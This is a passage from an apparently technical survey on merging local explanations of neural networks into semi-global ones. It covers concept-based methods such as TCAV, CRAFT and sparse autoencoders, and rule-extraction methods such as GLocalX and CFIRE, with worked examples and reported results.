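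$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}$$

The value of a set S of explanations is the total importance of the features that appear in it, counting each feature once:

$$c(S) = \sum_{j\ \text{in}\ S} I_j$$

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so SP-LIME repeatedly adds the explanation that raises the total most.

Suppose three explanations use the features {a, b, c}, {b, c} and {d}, every score is 1, and the user has time to read two. Features a and d each appear once and have importance 1, while b and c each appear twice and have importance √2 ≈ 1.41. The first explanation has the highest total importance, 1 + √2 + √2 ≈ 3.83, so SP-LIME picks it first. It then picks the third, which adds d, because the second adds no new features. Ranking the explanations by total importance alone would have selected the first two and left out d.

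Ribeiro and colleagues call this total "coverage", but it measures the importance of the features shown, not the share of inputs to which the explanations apply. In the example, the user never learns that b and c also occur without a. The user could also miss that a word plays different roles in different sentences. In Ribeiro and colleagues' experiments, people made better choices between models and between features when SP-LIME picked the explanations than when they were picked at random, which shows that the selection is useful but not that it represents the model.

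### Which average?

SP-LIME's importance score can also rank words globally, but it tends to favour common words because every occurrence adds to the sum. NormLIME, which Ahern and colleagues proposed in 2019, corrects for this by averaging a feature's scores over the explanations that contain it, separately for each class. It also gives more weight to scores that make up a large share of their explanation's total.

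van der Linden and colleagues compared SP-LIME's importance with two alternatives. One is the average absolute score over the explanations that contain the word. The other multiplies SP-LIME's importance by a factor between 0 and 1, which is high for a word whose scores are concentrated in one class and low for a word whose scores are spread over many. They compute the spread with entropy.

For example, "the" might have a score of 0.01 in 400 explanations, evenly spread over all classes, and "hockey" a score of 0.5 in six explanations, all in the hockey class:

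| Measure | "the" | "hockey" |
|---|---|---|
| SP-LIME importance | 2.00 | 1.73 |
| Average | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Weighted by class | 0.00 | 1.73 |

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the measures on an LSTM that classifies the sentiment of short reviews and on a convolutional network that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed words from each text in order of global importance under each measure and recorded how far the probability of the predicted class fell. Both alternatives did clearly better than SP-LIME's importance, which did only slightly better than removing words at random and no better for the first few words.

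The plain average did slightly better than the class-weighted score on reviews, but the class-weighted score did better by a wider margin on newsgroup posts. Reviews have only two classes, so evidence against one is evidence for the other. Newsgroup posts have 20, and "hockey" might score high in posts about sport but low in posts about other topics, which would pull down its average. The best formula therefore depends on the task, and a user who tries only one can't tell whether it suits the model.

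### Clustering heatmaps by position

Heatmaps offer no words to count, only pixel positions, and Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, uses these positions to cluster them:

1. Compute a relevance-propagation heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to one small size, so that each becomes a list of the same length.
3. Link each heatmap to those most similar to it, and split the resulting network where there are few links. This is spectral clustering.
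4. Look at some images from each cluster and judge whether the highlighted parts belong to the intended task.

SpRAy can find a shortcut without anyone suspecting it beforehand. In PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs, it revealed that a classifier was using a watermark to recognise horses. The watermark appeared in about 20% of the horse photographs in the training data. A person checking a handful of heatmaps could easily have missed the pattern or taken it for an oddity of one picture.

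In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens object that SpRAy groups images by where the relevance is rather than by what it covers. Suppose three 2 × 2 heatmaps each have one bright cell. It covers a watermark at the bottom left in the first, a watermark at the top right in the second, and a horse's head at the top right in the third. The second and third heatmaps are identical, so SpRAy would group a watermark with a head and separate the two watermarks. SpRAy works best for shortcuts that appear in the same place across images. Later prototype methods avoid comparing pixel positions by clustering images according to the relevance of the network's internal concepts.

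### Averaging by the name of a segment

Global Saliency, which Pfau and colleagues proposed in 2019, makes heatmaps comparable by identifying the objects they cover. A segmentation model outlines one kind of object, such as the ink marks that doctors draw next to skin lesions, and Global Saliency averages the heatmap over the pixels inside the outlines in all images. But a score of 15 for ink is hard to interpret without another score to compare it with, such as the score for the lesion itself.

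Segment Attribution Tables, which Hinns and Martens introduced in 2025, provide such comparisons by scoring many named segments at once. For segment i, with Zᵢ pixels and the heatmap A, the score is

$$\bar a_i = \frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{segment } i} A_{x,y}$$

The tables use the absolute value of this average, so positive and negative pixels within a segment cancel out. Averaging over images then requires deciding how to treat images that lack a segment. Suppose a watermark scores 0.8 in one image out of four, and eyes score 0.3 in all four. If the average includes only images with a watermark, the watermark scores 0.8 and ranks first. If missing segments count as 0, it scores 0.2 and ranks below the eyes. Hinns and Martens report both versions because counting missing segments as 0 can hide rare shortcuts.

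To test the tables, they trained networks to distinguish horses from zebras, adding a watermark in a random corner of some zebra photographs. They varied the share of zebra photographs with watermarks and examined each network on test images that all had them. The watermark clearly stood out in the table once about 15% of the zebra photographs were marked. Accuracy stayed fairly stable up to 25%, where the networks did 3.6 percentage points better on watermarked test images than on clean ones. In the most extreme case, this gap reached 50 points, and the network classified every clean image as a horse.

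So the table revealed the shortcut before accuracy did. But Hinns and Martens had already added "watermark" to the list of 12 segments, replacing "neck", which had mattered least. The test therefore shows that the tables can confirm a suspected shortcut. It doesn't show that they can find one nobody had thought of, as SpRAy did. The test images were also favourable because every one contained the watermark. In an ordinary sample, a rare watermark would supply far fewer scores.

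ChatGPT suggested 12 characteristic parts for each class, and Hinns and Martens then edited the lists. The segmenter has to find these parts, and its errors can change the ranking. If it often misses a zebra's hooves, they will rank low in the version that counts missing segments as 0, however much the network relies on them. Methods that name segments thus depend on the segmenter and the chosen labels instead of on position.

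The tables can still be informative about known risks. Hinns and Martens compared two networks that recognise actions such as climbing and fishing. The first was trained on photographs that nearly always showed each action in the same surroundings, while the second was also trained on photographs with other surroundings. In all three classes they examined, the person was more important for the second network than for the first, and rock or water was generally less important. But the person ranked first in only one of the six tables.

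### Words that depend on their context

Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024) aggregate Anchors explanations for text. An anchor here is a set of words that almost always keeps the prediction the same when other words change. Counting how often each word serves as an anchor gives a global list for each class. Anchors runs the model many times for every text, so much of their work goes into making the aggregation faster. They also correct for a bias towards words that are frequent but have little effect. For example, a simple count would rank "the" above "awful" if "the" were an anchor by chance in 1% of 10,000 reviews (100 times) and "awful" were an anchor in 90% of the 80 reviews that contain it (72 times).

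A single list for a whole class also leaves out each word's role in its sentence. *EMMM, Explain Me My Model! Explainable Machine Generated Text Detection in Dialogues* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies a detector that decides whether a person or a chatbot wrote a customer's message. It divides each message into dialogue acts, such as stating the preferred area for a hotel, then aggregates the word scores separately for each act. Where a message states a travel need, "any recommendations?" points to a chatbot, and "my wife" to a person.

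Yuan and colleagues compared word lists grouped by dialogue act with one global list by removing up to 20 of the highest-ranked words and measuring the effect on the detector. Removing words from the grouped lists had a larger effect on two datasets, for both classes and with two ways of aggregating, and all the differences were statistically significant. The scores were lower for messages that the detector attributed to people. The researchers explain this by the greater variety of human language, which makes the top words less likely to occur in any particular message.

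As with image segments, the gain depends on other models. Yuan and colleagues use one model to identify the dialogue acts and another to match words to them. A mistake by either model puts a word's score in the wrong group, where it may look like a pattern in the detector's behavior.

### Channels and heartbeats

The channels of a time series are already comparable, and averaging explanations by channel has led to changes in real models. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* averaged SHAP values by channel and found that weather data contributed little to predictions of radio link failures. Removing the parts of a transformer that processed unimportant inputs halved its parameters and improved its F1 score. An LSTM-based model lost 92% of its parameters and remained about as accurate. These results confirm that the models could do without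 the removed inputs, but not that the original models had ignored them.

Positive and negative scores can cancel out across recordings just as they can across time steps, so signed and absolute averages may rank the channels differently. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* (Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim, 2026) computes both averages and keeps only the channels that rank high on each. On real data, this removed 80–90% of the input, and classifiers trained on the rest were about as accurate as those trained on the full input.

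For series with one channel, Serramazza and colleagues average the explanations by time point instead. On synthetic data, their method recovered over 90% of the informative time points, while older selection methods recovered at most 33%. The average is useful only if the same time point has a similar meaning in every series.

In electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, the same moment in two recordings usually falls at different points in the heartbeat. Suppose two recordings both start at the beginning of a beat, one from a heart at 60 beats per minute and one from a heart at 75. Two seconds later, the first heart is starting a new beat and the second is halfway between two beats. Averaging the heatmaps at that moment would mix unrelated parts of the heartbeat.

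According to Cavus and colleagues, Wagner and colleagues align the attributions beat by beat before aggregating them over patients with the same condition. One can do this by finding the peak of each beat and cutting out a window around it, so that each position in the window corresponds to the same phase of every heartbeat. The peak is usually easy to find in the signal itself, whereas images and dialogues need a segmenter or a second language model to create such shared positions.

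But aligning the beats also removes the time between them. In atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder, beats come at irregular intervals, and a network may rely on this irregularity. An average over single beats could show the shape of a beat in detail and still miss the irregular rhythm.

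## Can the network's own concepts make explanations comparable across inputs?

A network that classifies photographs may provide a common set of features for explaining them, although photographs have no shared phases like those of a heartbeat. Each hidden layer turns an image into a list of activations, and each position in the list corresponds to the same unit for every image. If one direction in this space of activations corresponds to stripes, it does so whether the stripes are on a zebra at the left of the photograph or on a shirt at the right. A human-recognisable property that corresponds to a direction or unit inside a network is called a concept, and explanations could use concepts instead of pixel positions.

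### Testing a concept that the user chooses

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", a user goes through these steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and some random images.
2. Feed both sets through the network up to a chosen layer, and train a linear classifier to tell their activations apart.
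3. Take the vector v that is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photograph, compute how fast the zebra score rises when the activations move in the direction of v.

With a(x) as the layer's activations for image x, and h as the rest of the network up to the class score, the slope in step 4 is

$$S(x) = \nabla h\big(a(x)\big)\cdot v$$

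In a layer with two neurons, the vector v for "stripes" might be (0.6, 0.8). If the gradient for one zebra photograph is (2, −1), the slope along v is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so slightly more "stripes" would raise the score. If the gradient for another photograph is (1, −1), the slope is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, so slightly more "stripes" would lower it.

The TCAV score is the share of the class's images with a positive slope. If 82 of 100 zebra photographs have one, the score is 0.82. This score is semi-global because it aggregates 100 local slopes and holds for one class, though Kim and her co-authors call it a global explanation.

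The score ignores the size of the slopes. If the 82 positive slopes are all 0.01 and the 18 negative ones are all −5, the score is still 0.82, although the average slope is −0.89. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a version that averages the slopes instead, which accounts for their size but lets positive and negative slopes cancel. Neither version identifies the 18 exceptions, which could be scattered at random or could all be zebras behind a fence.

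Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure with different random images, typically 500 times, and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This test removed "dotted", which had scored high for zebras in one layer. It would also remove some concepts that matter. In the product model x₁x₂ with inputs of −1 and 1, the slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is positive for half of the inputs. The score for x₁ is therefore exactly 0.5, so the test would discard x₁ even though the output depends on it.

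To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and her co-authors trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. The share of wrong captions differed from network to network. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to measure how much each one relied on the picture, and the TCAV scores closely matched the results. Fifty people looked at heatmaps from two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption had mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. The participants didn't use TCAV scores, so the study shows that heatmaps failed to convey this information, but not that people would have done better with TCAV.

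TCAV has also helped explain the errors of a network that graded diabetic eye disease and often rated mild cases as moderate. It showed that a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease had a fairly high score for the mild grade. A doctor who saw this said she would like to tell the model to give these aneurysms less weight for mild cases.

The first objection to TCAV is that it can only test concepts that a user has thought of and can illustrate. The images the user chooses can also contain something unintended. When Kim and her colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to the concept "CEO", the top three were pinstripes, presumably because CEOs wear suits. A high score for "CEO" might therefore reflect the network's sensitivity to suits.

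### Extracting concepts automatically

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) responded to this objection in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* with ACE, which finds the concepts automatically. ACE cuts 50 images of a class into segments at three levels of detail, resizes each segment and feeds it through the network. It then clusters the segments by their activations, removes outliers and gives each cluster a TCAV score.

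The clusters made sense to people. Thirty participants correctly picked the odd one out among six segments 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for hand-labelled concepts. But when asked to describe a concept in one word, only 56% on average chose the most frequent word or a synonym. ACE removes the need to choose concepts in advance, but a person still has to name the ones it finds.

For the class "basketball", the most important concept in Inception v3 was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Ghorbani and his co-authors found jerseys in 48 of the 50 training images they checked. They also pasted segments of a class's four most important concepts at random onto a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network correctly classified more than 80% of these collages, which suggests that it can classify images with little information about how the parts fit together.

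ACE assigns each segment to exactly one cluster, then removes outliers, which discards concepts that occur in only a few images. Grass that appears behind one police van is probably irrelevant, but the same step would also discard a rare shortcut.

CRAFT, which Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) introduced, allows one piece of an image to contain several concepts. It takes the images that the network assigns to a class, rightly or wrongly, and cuts random crops from them. With the activations of all crops as the rows of a matrix A, it looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries:

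$$\min_{U\ge 0,\;W\ge 0}\ \tfrac12\,\lVert A - UW^\top\rVert_F^2$$

The columns of W are the concept directions, and U lists how much of each concept every crop contains. If "wheel" is (2, 1, 0) and "grass" is (0, 0, 3), a crop with activations (4, 2, 3) contains two units of wheel and one of grass.

CRAFT measures how much each concept matters by multiplying each concept's amount by a random number between 0 and 1, running the rest of the network and recording how the output varies. A concept's total Sobol index is the share of this variation that remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held fixed. If the output is the sum of two such random numbers, each has an index of 0.5. If it is their product, each has an index of 4/7 ≈ 0.57. The two indices then add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction, so these scores can distinguish a product from a sum. However, they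 have no sign, so they don't show whether a concept raises or lowers the class score.

In one example, a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon "shovel". CRAFT found two influential concepts, which Fel and colleagues interpret as "dirt" and "ski pants". Both occur in training photographs of shovels, where people are clearing snow.

They also tested whether such explanations help people predict a network's decisions. Online participants studied images together with the network's predictions and an explanation, and then had to predict its decisions on new images. The table divides their accuracy by that of people who received no explanations, so anything above 1 is an improvement:

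| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Fossil leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT, concepts and heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

In the first task, where the network had learned a biased rule, the concepts alone helped people a great deal, and heatmaps showing where each concept occurred in the image helped further. In the last task, which concerned complicated errors, people did no better with any of the methods than with no explanation, and they did worse with ACE and CRAFT. Concepts seem most useful when a simple rule explains much of what the network does.

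### Tracing one concept through one prediction

Concept relevance propagation starts from a single prediction instead of a class. *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) treats each channel (feature map) of a convolutional layer as a concept. Ordinary relevance propagation passes the class score back through all channels at once. In concept relevance propagation, the user sets the relevance of every channel but one to 0 before propagating down to the pixels. If the score for "dog" is 10 and a channel for fur receives 6 of it, the heatmap shows where the fur is, and its pixels add up to 6 (provided the propagation rules conserve relevance).

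The heatmap still doesn't show that the channel responds to fur, so the method adds reference images, which are the images in a dataset where the channel had the most relevance for the class. It selects them by relevance because a channel can be active without contributing to the prediction. In one VGG-16 network, four filters responded to buttons. For remote controls, the two filters for round buttons received positive relevance and the filter for keyboard keys received negative relevance. For laptops it was almost the reverse. Clustering images by activation could miss this difference.

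Achtibat and his co-authors tested the explanations with 25 people per method. They had trained two networks, one of which relied on a black border around the image, and the participants had to decide whether the border had influenced a prediction:

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
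| Concept relevance propagation | 89.1% | 72.6% |

People who saw concept relevance propagation gave it the lowest clarity ratings of any method, probably because they had more to look at. Those who saw Integrated Gradients did little better than chance but were the most confident. Participants knew the border might be the problem, so the study measures how well people can confirm a suspicion. Finding an unexpected shortcut among hundreds of channels would be harder.

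The number of maps is also a problem. Kondapaneni, Marks and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Less is More* that a ResNet-34 produces about 8,000 channel maps for one image. They reduce these to ten with the same kind of matrix factorisation as CRAFT. But the ten maps still consist of pixel positions, so a white wing patch on one bird can't be matched directly with the patch on another. They therefore compare each of the ten maps with all the channel maps of the same photograph, which gives a list of similarities with one entry per channel. Since the channels are the same for every photograph, they can cluster the lists from different photographs. In their experiments on birds, this produced at most seven clusters per class.

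### Typical strategies within a class

If each channel has a relevance score, a whole prediction can be written as a vector of these scores. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compute this vector for every training image of a class and look for groups. SpRAy grouped heatmaps by the position of the relevance, whereas this method, prototypical concept-based explanations, groups predictions by the concepts behind them. It assumes that the vectors ν of class k come from a mixture of bell-shaped clouds:

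$$p^k(\nu) = \sum_i \lambda_i^k\,\mathcal N(\nu;\ \mu_i^k, \Sigma_i^k)$$

The weight λ is the share of predictions that belong to a cloud, μ is the cloud's centre, and Σ describes its spread and which concepts vary together. Each centre is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at this class. The method illustrates each prototype with the training image nearest to the centre.

We can then compare a new prediction with its closest prototype. Suppose a flamingo prototype has relevances of 0.4 for feathers, 0.4 for red and 0.2 for water, and a new photograph has 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Subtracting the prototype's relevances from the photograph's gives (0, −0.3, 0.3), so the network relied less on red and more on water than it usually does. A prediction that is unlikely under all the clouds can trigger a warning.

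Keeping the spread, Σ, as well as the centre preserves information that an average loses. Averages of SHAP values could not distinguish the product x₁x₂ from the sum (x₁ + x₂)/2, but Σ could, because the two features' SHAP values are always equal in the product and vary independently in the sum. Using two clouds would also separate the product's positive predictions from its negative ones.

For networks trained on ImageNet, some prototypes revealed wrong labels, such as buses in the class "passenger car" and tigers in the class "tiger cat". Others pointed to shortcuts, including cats in cartons, dogs with tennis balls and lynxes behind fences. Dreyer and colleagues had not specified any of these in advance. But the user chooses the number of clouds, and a strategy that occurs in only a few images may not get its own cloud.

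### Channels with several meanings

All of this assumes that a channel means the same thing in every image, which is not always true. In a VGG-16 network, Achtibat and colleagues found that filter 361 responded to a faint watermark that occurred in several classes, including "safe", "whistle" and "can opener". The same filter also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web. A high relevance for filter 361 can therefore indicate a shortcut in one photograph and legitimate evidence in another. Viewing reference images separately for each class reveals these different uses, but the vector still has only one entry for all of them.

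Sparse autoencoders try to give each meaning its own entry. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a few active features from a large dictionary:

$$z = \phi(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function φ sets most entries of z to 0, and training makes the reconstruction ĥ as close to h as possible. Suppose that, in a layer with two neurons, whiskers correspond to the direction (1, 0), webs to (0, 1) and letters to (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to both whiskers and letters. Activations of (1.4, 1.4) could come from whiskers and webs together or from letters alone. The autoencoder represents them as letters because that takes only one active feature. It can therefore separate more concepts than the layer has neurons, as long as few occur at once.

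A bigger dictionary does not always produce clearer concepts. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched features from two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2, with concepts that people had annotated, and checked the matches by altering specific attributes. Increasing the number of features relative to the size of the model's vectors could make the agreement worse, possibly because a large dictionary splits a concept among several features.

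Features must also be stable to serve as common units. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models rather than vision models in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. When they replaced one word with a synonym, only 66% to 73% of the most active features stayed the same. When they chose the replacement to cause as much change as possible, only 20% to 30% stayed the same.

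The models themselves seemed much less affected. Li and his co-authors trained simple classifiers to detect the general subject of a text, such as business news, from the models' activations. After the adversarial replacements, these classifiers missed the subject at most 4.5 percentage points more often. This suggests that much of the instability comes from the autoencoder, although a classifier for one broad subject would not detect every change in the activations.

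Replacing words with synonyms never switched off the features that Li and colleagues had selected as the most active, so the changes must have affected weaker ones. Comparing only the strongest features may therefore be safer than comparing the whole list when grouping ordinary texts by concept. This would not protect against deliberate manipulation, because adversarial replacements could also switch off strong features. Li and colleagues do not think their results rule out sparse autoencoders, and they hope later methods will filter out the unreliable features. Their experiments do not show whether small changes to a photograph have a similar effect on vision models.

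### The choice of layer and what the concepts leave out

Concept scores also depend on the layer. Kim and colleagues found that a linear classifier could detect colours well in every layer they examined, but detected objects and people better in the higher layers. The influence of stripes on "zebra" appeared in earlier layers, while the influence of a race concept on "ping-pong ball" grew towards the output. A TCAV score therefore applies only to the layer where it was computed. Fel and colleagues add that the slopes become noisier the further the layer is from the output.

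CRAFT reduces the dependence on one layer by examining several. If a concept is hard to understand, the user takes the 10% of crops where it is most present and factorises their activations in an earlier layer, where the network has not yet merged the concept's parts. In an odd-one-out test with crops, people without machine-learning experience were right 61% of the time for the original concepts and 67% for these sub-concepts. Experts improved from 70% to 75%, a difference that could be due to chance. The user still has to decide which concepts to split.

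A list of concepts can also miss part of what the network uses. Suppose the crop made of wheels and grass had a fourth activation of 0.1 that neither concept accounts for. This error is small compared with the other activations of 4, 2 and 3, but it may determine the prediction if the next layer multiplies the fourth activation by 100. A better test than reconstruction error is therefore to run the rest of the network on the reconstructed activations and see whether the output stays the same. Fel and his co-authors made a related check on more than 100,000 images by adding or removing the most important concepts and measuring the output. The output changed faster when they ranked the concepts by Sobol index than when they ranked them by TCAV score.

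Dreyer and colleagues avoid the gap by using every channel as a concept, so that nothing in the layer is left out. But this makes the vectors long, and some entries are identified only by a number, such as filter 361. Their prototypes also can't be carried over to another network, where channel 361 will respond to something else. User-chosen concepts can be carried over, because the same photographs can define "striped" in every network even though the resulting direction differs. Kim and her co-authors could therefore test the same concept in both GoogLeNet and Inception v3.

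## Can local explanations be merged into rules?

Rules pair conditions with an outcome, so they show which combinations of concepts or columns lead to which prediction. A list of the concepts or columns that a network relies on doesn't show this. For example, the product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 have identical charts of mean absolute SHAP values but different rules. The product is 1 if both features are 1 or both are −1, while the average is 1 only if both are 1. Anyone who can run the model can also test a rule on new inputs by counting how many it covers and how often the model's output agrees.

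Some local explanation methods, such as Anchors and LORE, already produce rules. LORE generates artificial neighbours of an input, trains a small decision tree on the model's predictions for them, and returns the branch that contains the input. But a rule made for one input is usually narrow, and thousands of such rules are as hard to read as thousands of heatmaps.

### One merge, counted

Suppose that LORE explains two rejected loan applications with these rules, in thousands of dollars:

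- Income below 30 and debt above 10: deny.
- Income below 40 and debt above 20: deny.

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, combine such rules with an operation called join. When the two rules' ranges for a column overlap, join takes everything that either range includes, and it drops any column that only one rule mentions. Here the result is "income below 40 and debt above 10: deny". In a sample of 1,000 applicants, the merged rule might cover these four groups:

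| Income | Debt | Covered before the merge? | Applicants | Denials by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 30 | 10–20 | Yes | 60 | 57 |
| Below 30 | Above 20 | Yes | 40 | 40 |
| 30–40 | Above 20 | Yes | 50 | 46 |
| 30–40 | 10–20 | No | 50 | 15 |

The two original rules cover 150 applicants and are wrong about 7 of them, while the merged rule covers 200 and is wrong about 42. Merging raises coverage from 15% to 20% but lowers fidelity on the covered applicants from 95% to 79%. All 35 new errors come from the 50 applicants in the last group, which neither local rule covered. If the model had denied 45 of them, the merge would have added only 5 errors. Nobody can tell from the local rules how the model treats this group, so somebody has to compare the merged rule with the model's predictions.

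GLocalX starts with one rule per explained record. It repeatedly merges the two sets of rules that cover the most similar records and checks the result on a batch of 128 records. It keeps the merge only if it does not worsen a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules. It should reject the merge above, which lowers fidelity without shortening the rules.

If two rules with different outcomes cover the same record, GLocalX keeps the more faithful rule unchanged and trims the other, one column at a time. Suppose the merged denial rule conflicts with the rule "approve if income is above 35 and debt is below 15". Trimming limits the approval rule to incomes of at least 40 and debts of at most 10. This removes the conflict, but the approval rule no longer covers an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 12, even though the denial rule never applied to that applicant.

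At the end, GLocalX discards the least faithful rules. If several rules apply to a record, the most accurate one determines the prediction. If none apply, the prediction is the more common outcome.

### How few rules are enough for a table?

Setzu and his co-authors tested GLocalX on several kinds of model, including two neural networks. One predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other whether a defendant will reoffend. They compared it with decision trees and with CPAR, an older rule learner, all trained directly on the networks' predictions without any local explanations:

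| Method | Income: fidelity | Income: rules | Reoffending: fidelity | Reoffending: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 0.912 | 5 | 0.759 | 3 |
| Decision tree, at most four levels | 0.908 | 28 | 0.780 | 30 |
| Decision tree, unrestricted | 0.917 | 1,068 | 0.789 | 1,014 |
| CPAR | 0.929 | 100 | 0.821 | 69 |
| All local rules, unmerged | 0.880 | 6,838 | 0.627 | 1,515 |

GLocalX uses far fewer rules than the other methods, but its fidelity is no better than that of trees built without local explanations. Merging clearly helps with the model that predicts reoffending, where the unmerged rules are often misleading.

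The income results are less impressive than they look. Setzu and colleagues also ran a version of GLocalX without access to the real data, and its fidelity was the same as that of the unmerged rules for the network (0.880) and for two other models (0.876 and 0.854), probably because this version and the unmerged rules both almost always predicted the more common class. If so, always predicting that class would agree with the network 88% of the time, and the five rules raise this only to about 91%.

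Written rules also make some mistakes easy to spot. For a random forest that predicts reoffending, Setzu and colleagues print six rules with a fidelity of 0.86. One of them predicts that men under 45 with at least four prior offences will *not* reoffend. But in the paper's data, people predicted to reoffend average 9.9 prior offences and the others average 2.8, so the printed labels are probably swapped. A bar chart with "prior offences" at the top would not reveal this mistake, because it would look the same with either labelling.

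### Building rules from attributions

GLocalX needs local explanations that are already rules. Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2025), in *CFIRE*, start from attributions instead, such as those of LIME, Kernel SHAP or Integrated Gradients. For each class, their method goes through these steps:

1. For every input that the network assigns to the class, list the features that receive more than 1% of the total absolute attribution.
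2. Find sets of features that appear together in at least 1% of these lists.
3. For each set, take the inputs whose lists contain it and draw the smallest box around them, using only the features in the set. If the box also contains inputs from other classes, split it with a decision tree.
4. Pick boxes one at a time, always taking the one that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

Step 2 can produce a very large number of sets, because every part of a frequent set is also frequent. CFIRE therefore keeps a set only if adding any other feature would reduce the number of lists that contain it. If every list that contains income and debt also contains age, CFIRE keeps {income, debt, age} and drops {income, debt}. In an example with six lists and five features, this reduces 19 sets to 7 without losing information.

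The boxes never extend beyond the inputs that produced them. If the lowest income among the rejected applicants is 12,000 dollars, the rule doesn't cover somebody who earns 11,000, although the network would probably reject that person too. This limit tends to make the rules precise but incomplete.

Müller and his co-authors trained 50 networks on each of 14 tabular datasets. The comparison below is with a version of Anchors that may select as many local rules as it needs. F1 measures agreement with the network and penalises both wrong and missing answers:

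| Dataset | CFIRE: F1 | CFIRE: rules | Anchors: F1 | Anchors: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donation | 0.93 | 4.4 | 0.90 | 5.6 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.86 | 14.0 | 0.89 | 68.5 |
| Types of bean | 0.91 | 34.5 | 0.87 | 64.0 |
| Faults in steel plates | 0.76 | 17.8 | 0.84 | 70.1 |
| Types of wine | 0.66 | 4.3 | 0.87 | 10.4 |

Anchors had the higher F1 on eight of the 14 datasets and CFIRE on five, though CFIRE usually used fewer rules. On the wine dataset, CFIRE's rules were right 85% of the time when they applied, so much of its low score comes from inputs that no rule covered. CFIRE found at least one rule per class and did better than chance for 687 of the 700 networks. Anchors did so for 136 when it was limited to the same number of rules as CFIRE.

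The choice of attribution method can change the rules substantially. For one blood-donation network, the rules based on LIME predict a donation if the last one was recent and the total amount given is fairly large. The rules based on Integrated Gradients predict a donation whenever the amount is very large, and use recency only for the opposite class. The two sets have F1 scores of 0.899 and 0.895, so fidelity gives almost no reason to prefer either. Müller and colleagues run CFIRE with three attribution methods and keep the most accurate rules, which makes sense for prediction but doesn't show which features the network used.

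Rules can also predict well without matching the explanations they were built from. On a breast-cancer dataset, the LIME-based rules had an F1 of 0.82. But of the features in the rules that applied to a new input, LIME identified only 31% as important for that input.

### From subgraphs to formulas

Graphs have no columns for rules to refer to. *Global Explainability of GNNs via Logic Combination of Learned Concepts* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2022) introduces GLGExplainer, which uses clusters of local explanations instead. It first runs PGExplainer on every graph and splits the highlighted edges into connected pieces. A small graph network turns each piece into a list of ten numbers and assigns it to the nearest of a few prototypes, which serve as the concepts. Each graph then becomes a vector that records which concepts it contains. Finally, a network designed to yield logical formulas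 learns to predict the original network's output from these vectors.

If the concepts are house, grid and wheel, and PGExplainer highlights a house and a wheel in one graph, the vector is (1, 0, 1). The formula for a class might be "house and wheel, or house and grid". GLGExplainer trains the clusters and the formula together, so it groups subgraphs by what helps reproduce the predictions as well as by shape.

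Azzolin and his co-authors tested it on three datasets. The first contains 1,000 random graphs with up to three attached shapes, the second 4,337 molecules, and the third 1,760 networks of contacts around doctors and nurses in a hospital in Lyon:

| Task | Formula, in words | Fidelity on test graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the graph have exactly two of the three shapes? | At least two shapes | 0.96 |
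| Is the molecule mutagenic? | It contains a nitro group | 0.81 |
| Is the person at the centre a doctor or a nurse? | Nurses mostly meet nurses and patients, doctors mostly meet doctors | 0.85 |

The formula for the shapes differs from the true rule because the network had learned the wrong rule. The network misclassified every training graph that contained all three shapes. The formula revealed this mistake, which test accuracy could not have done because the test set had no such graphs. This is the best evidence that developers can learn something new about a network by merging local explanations.

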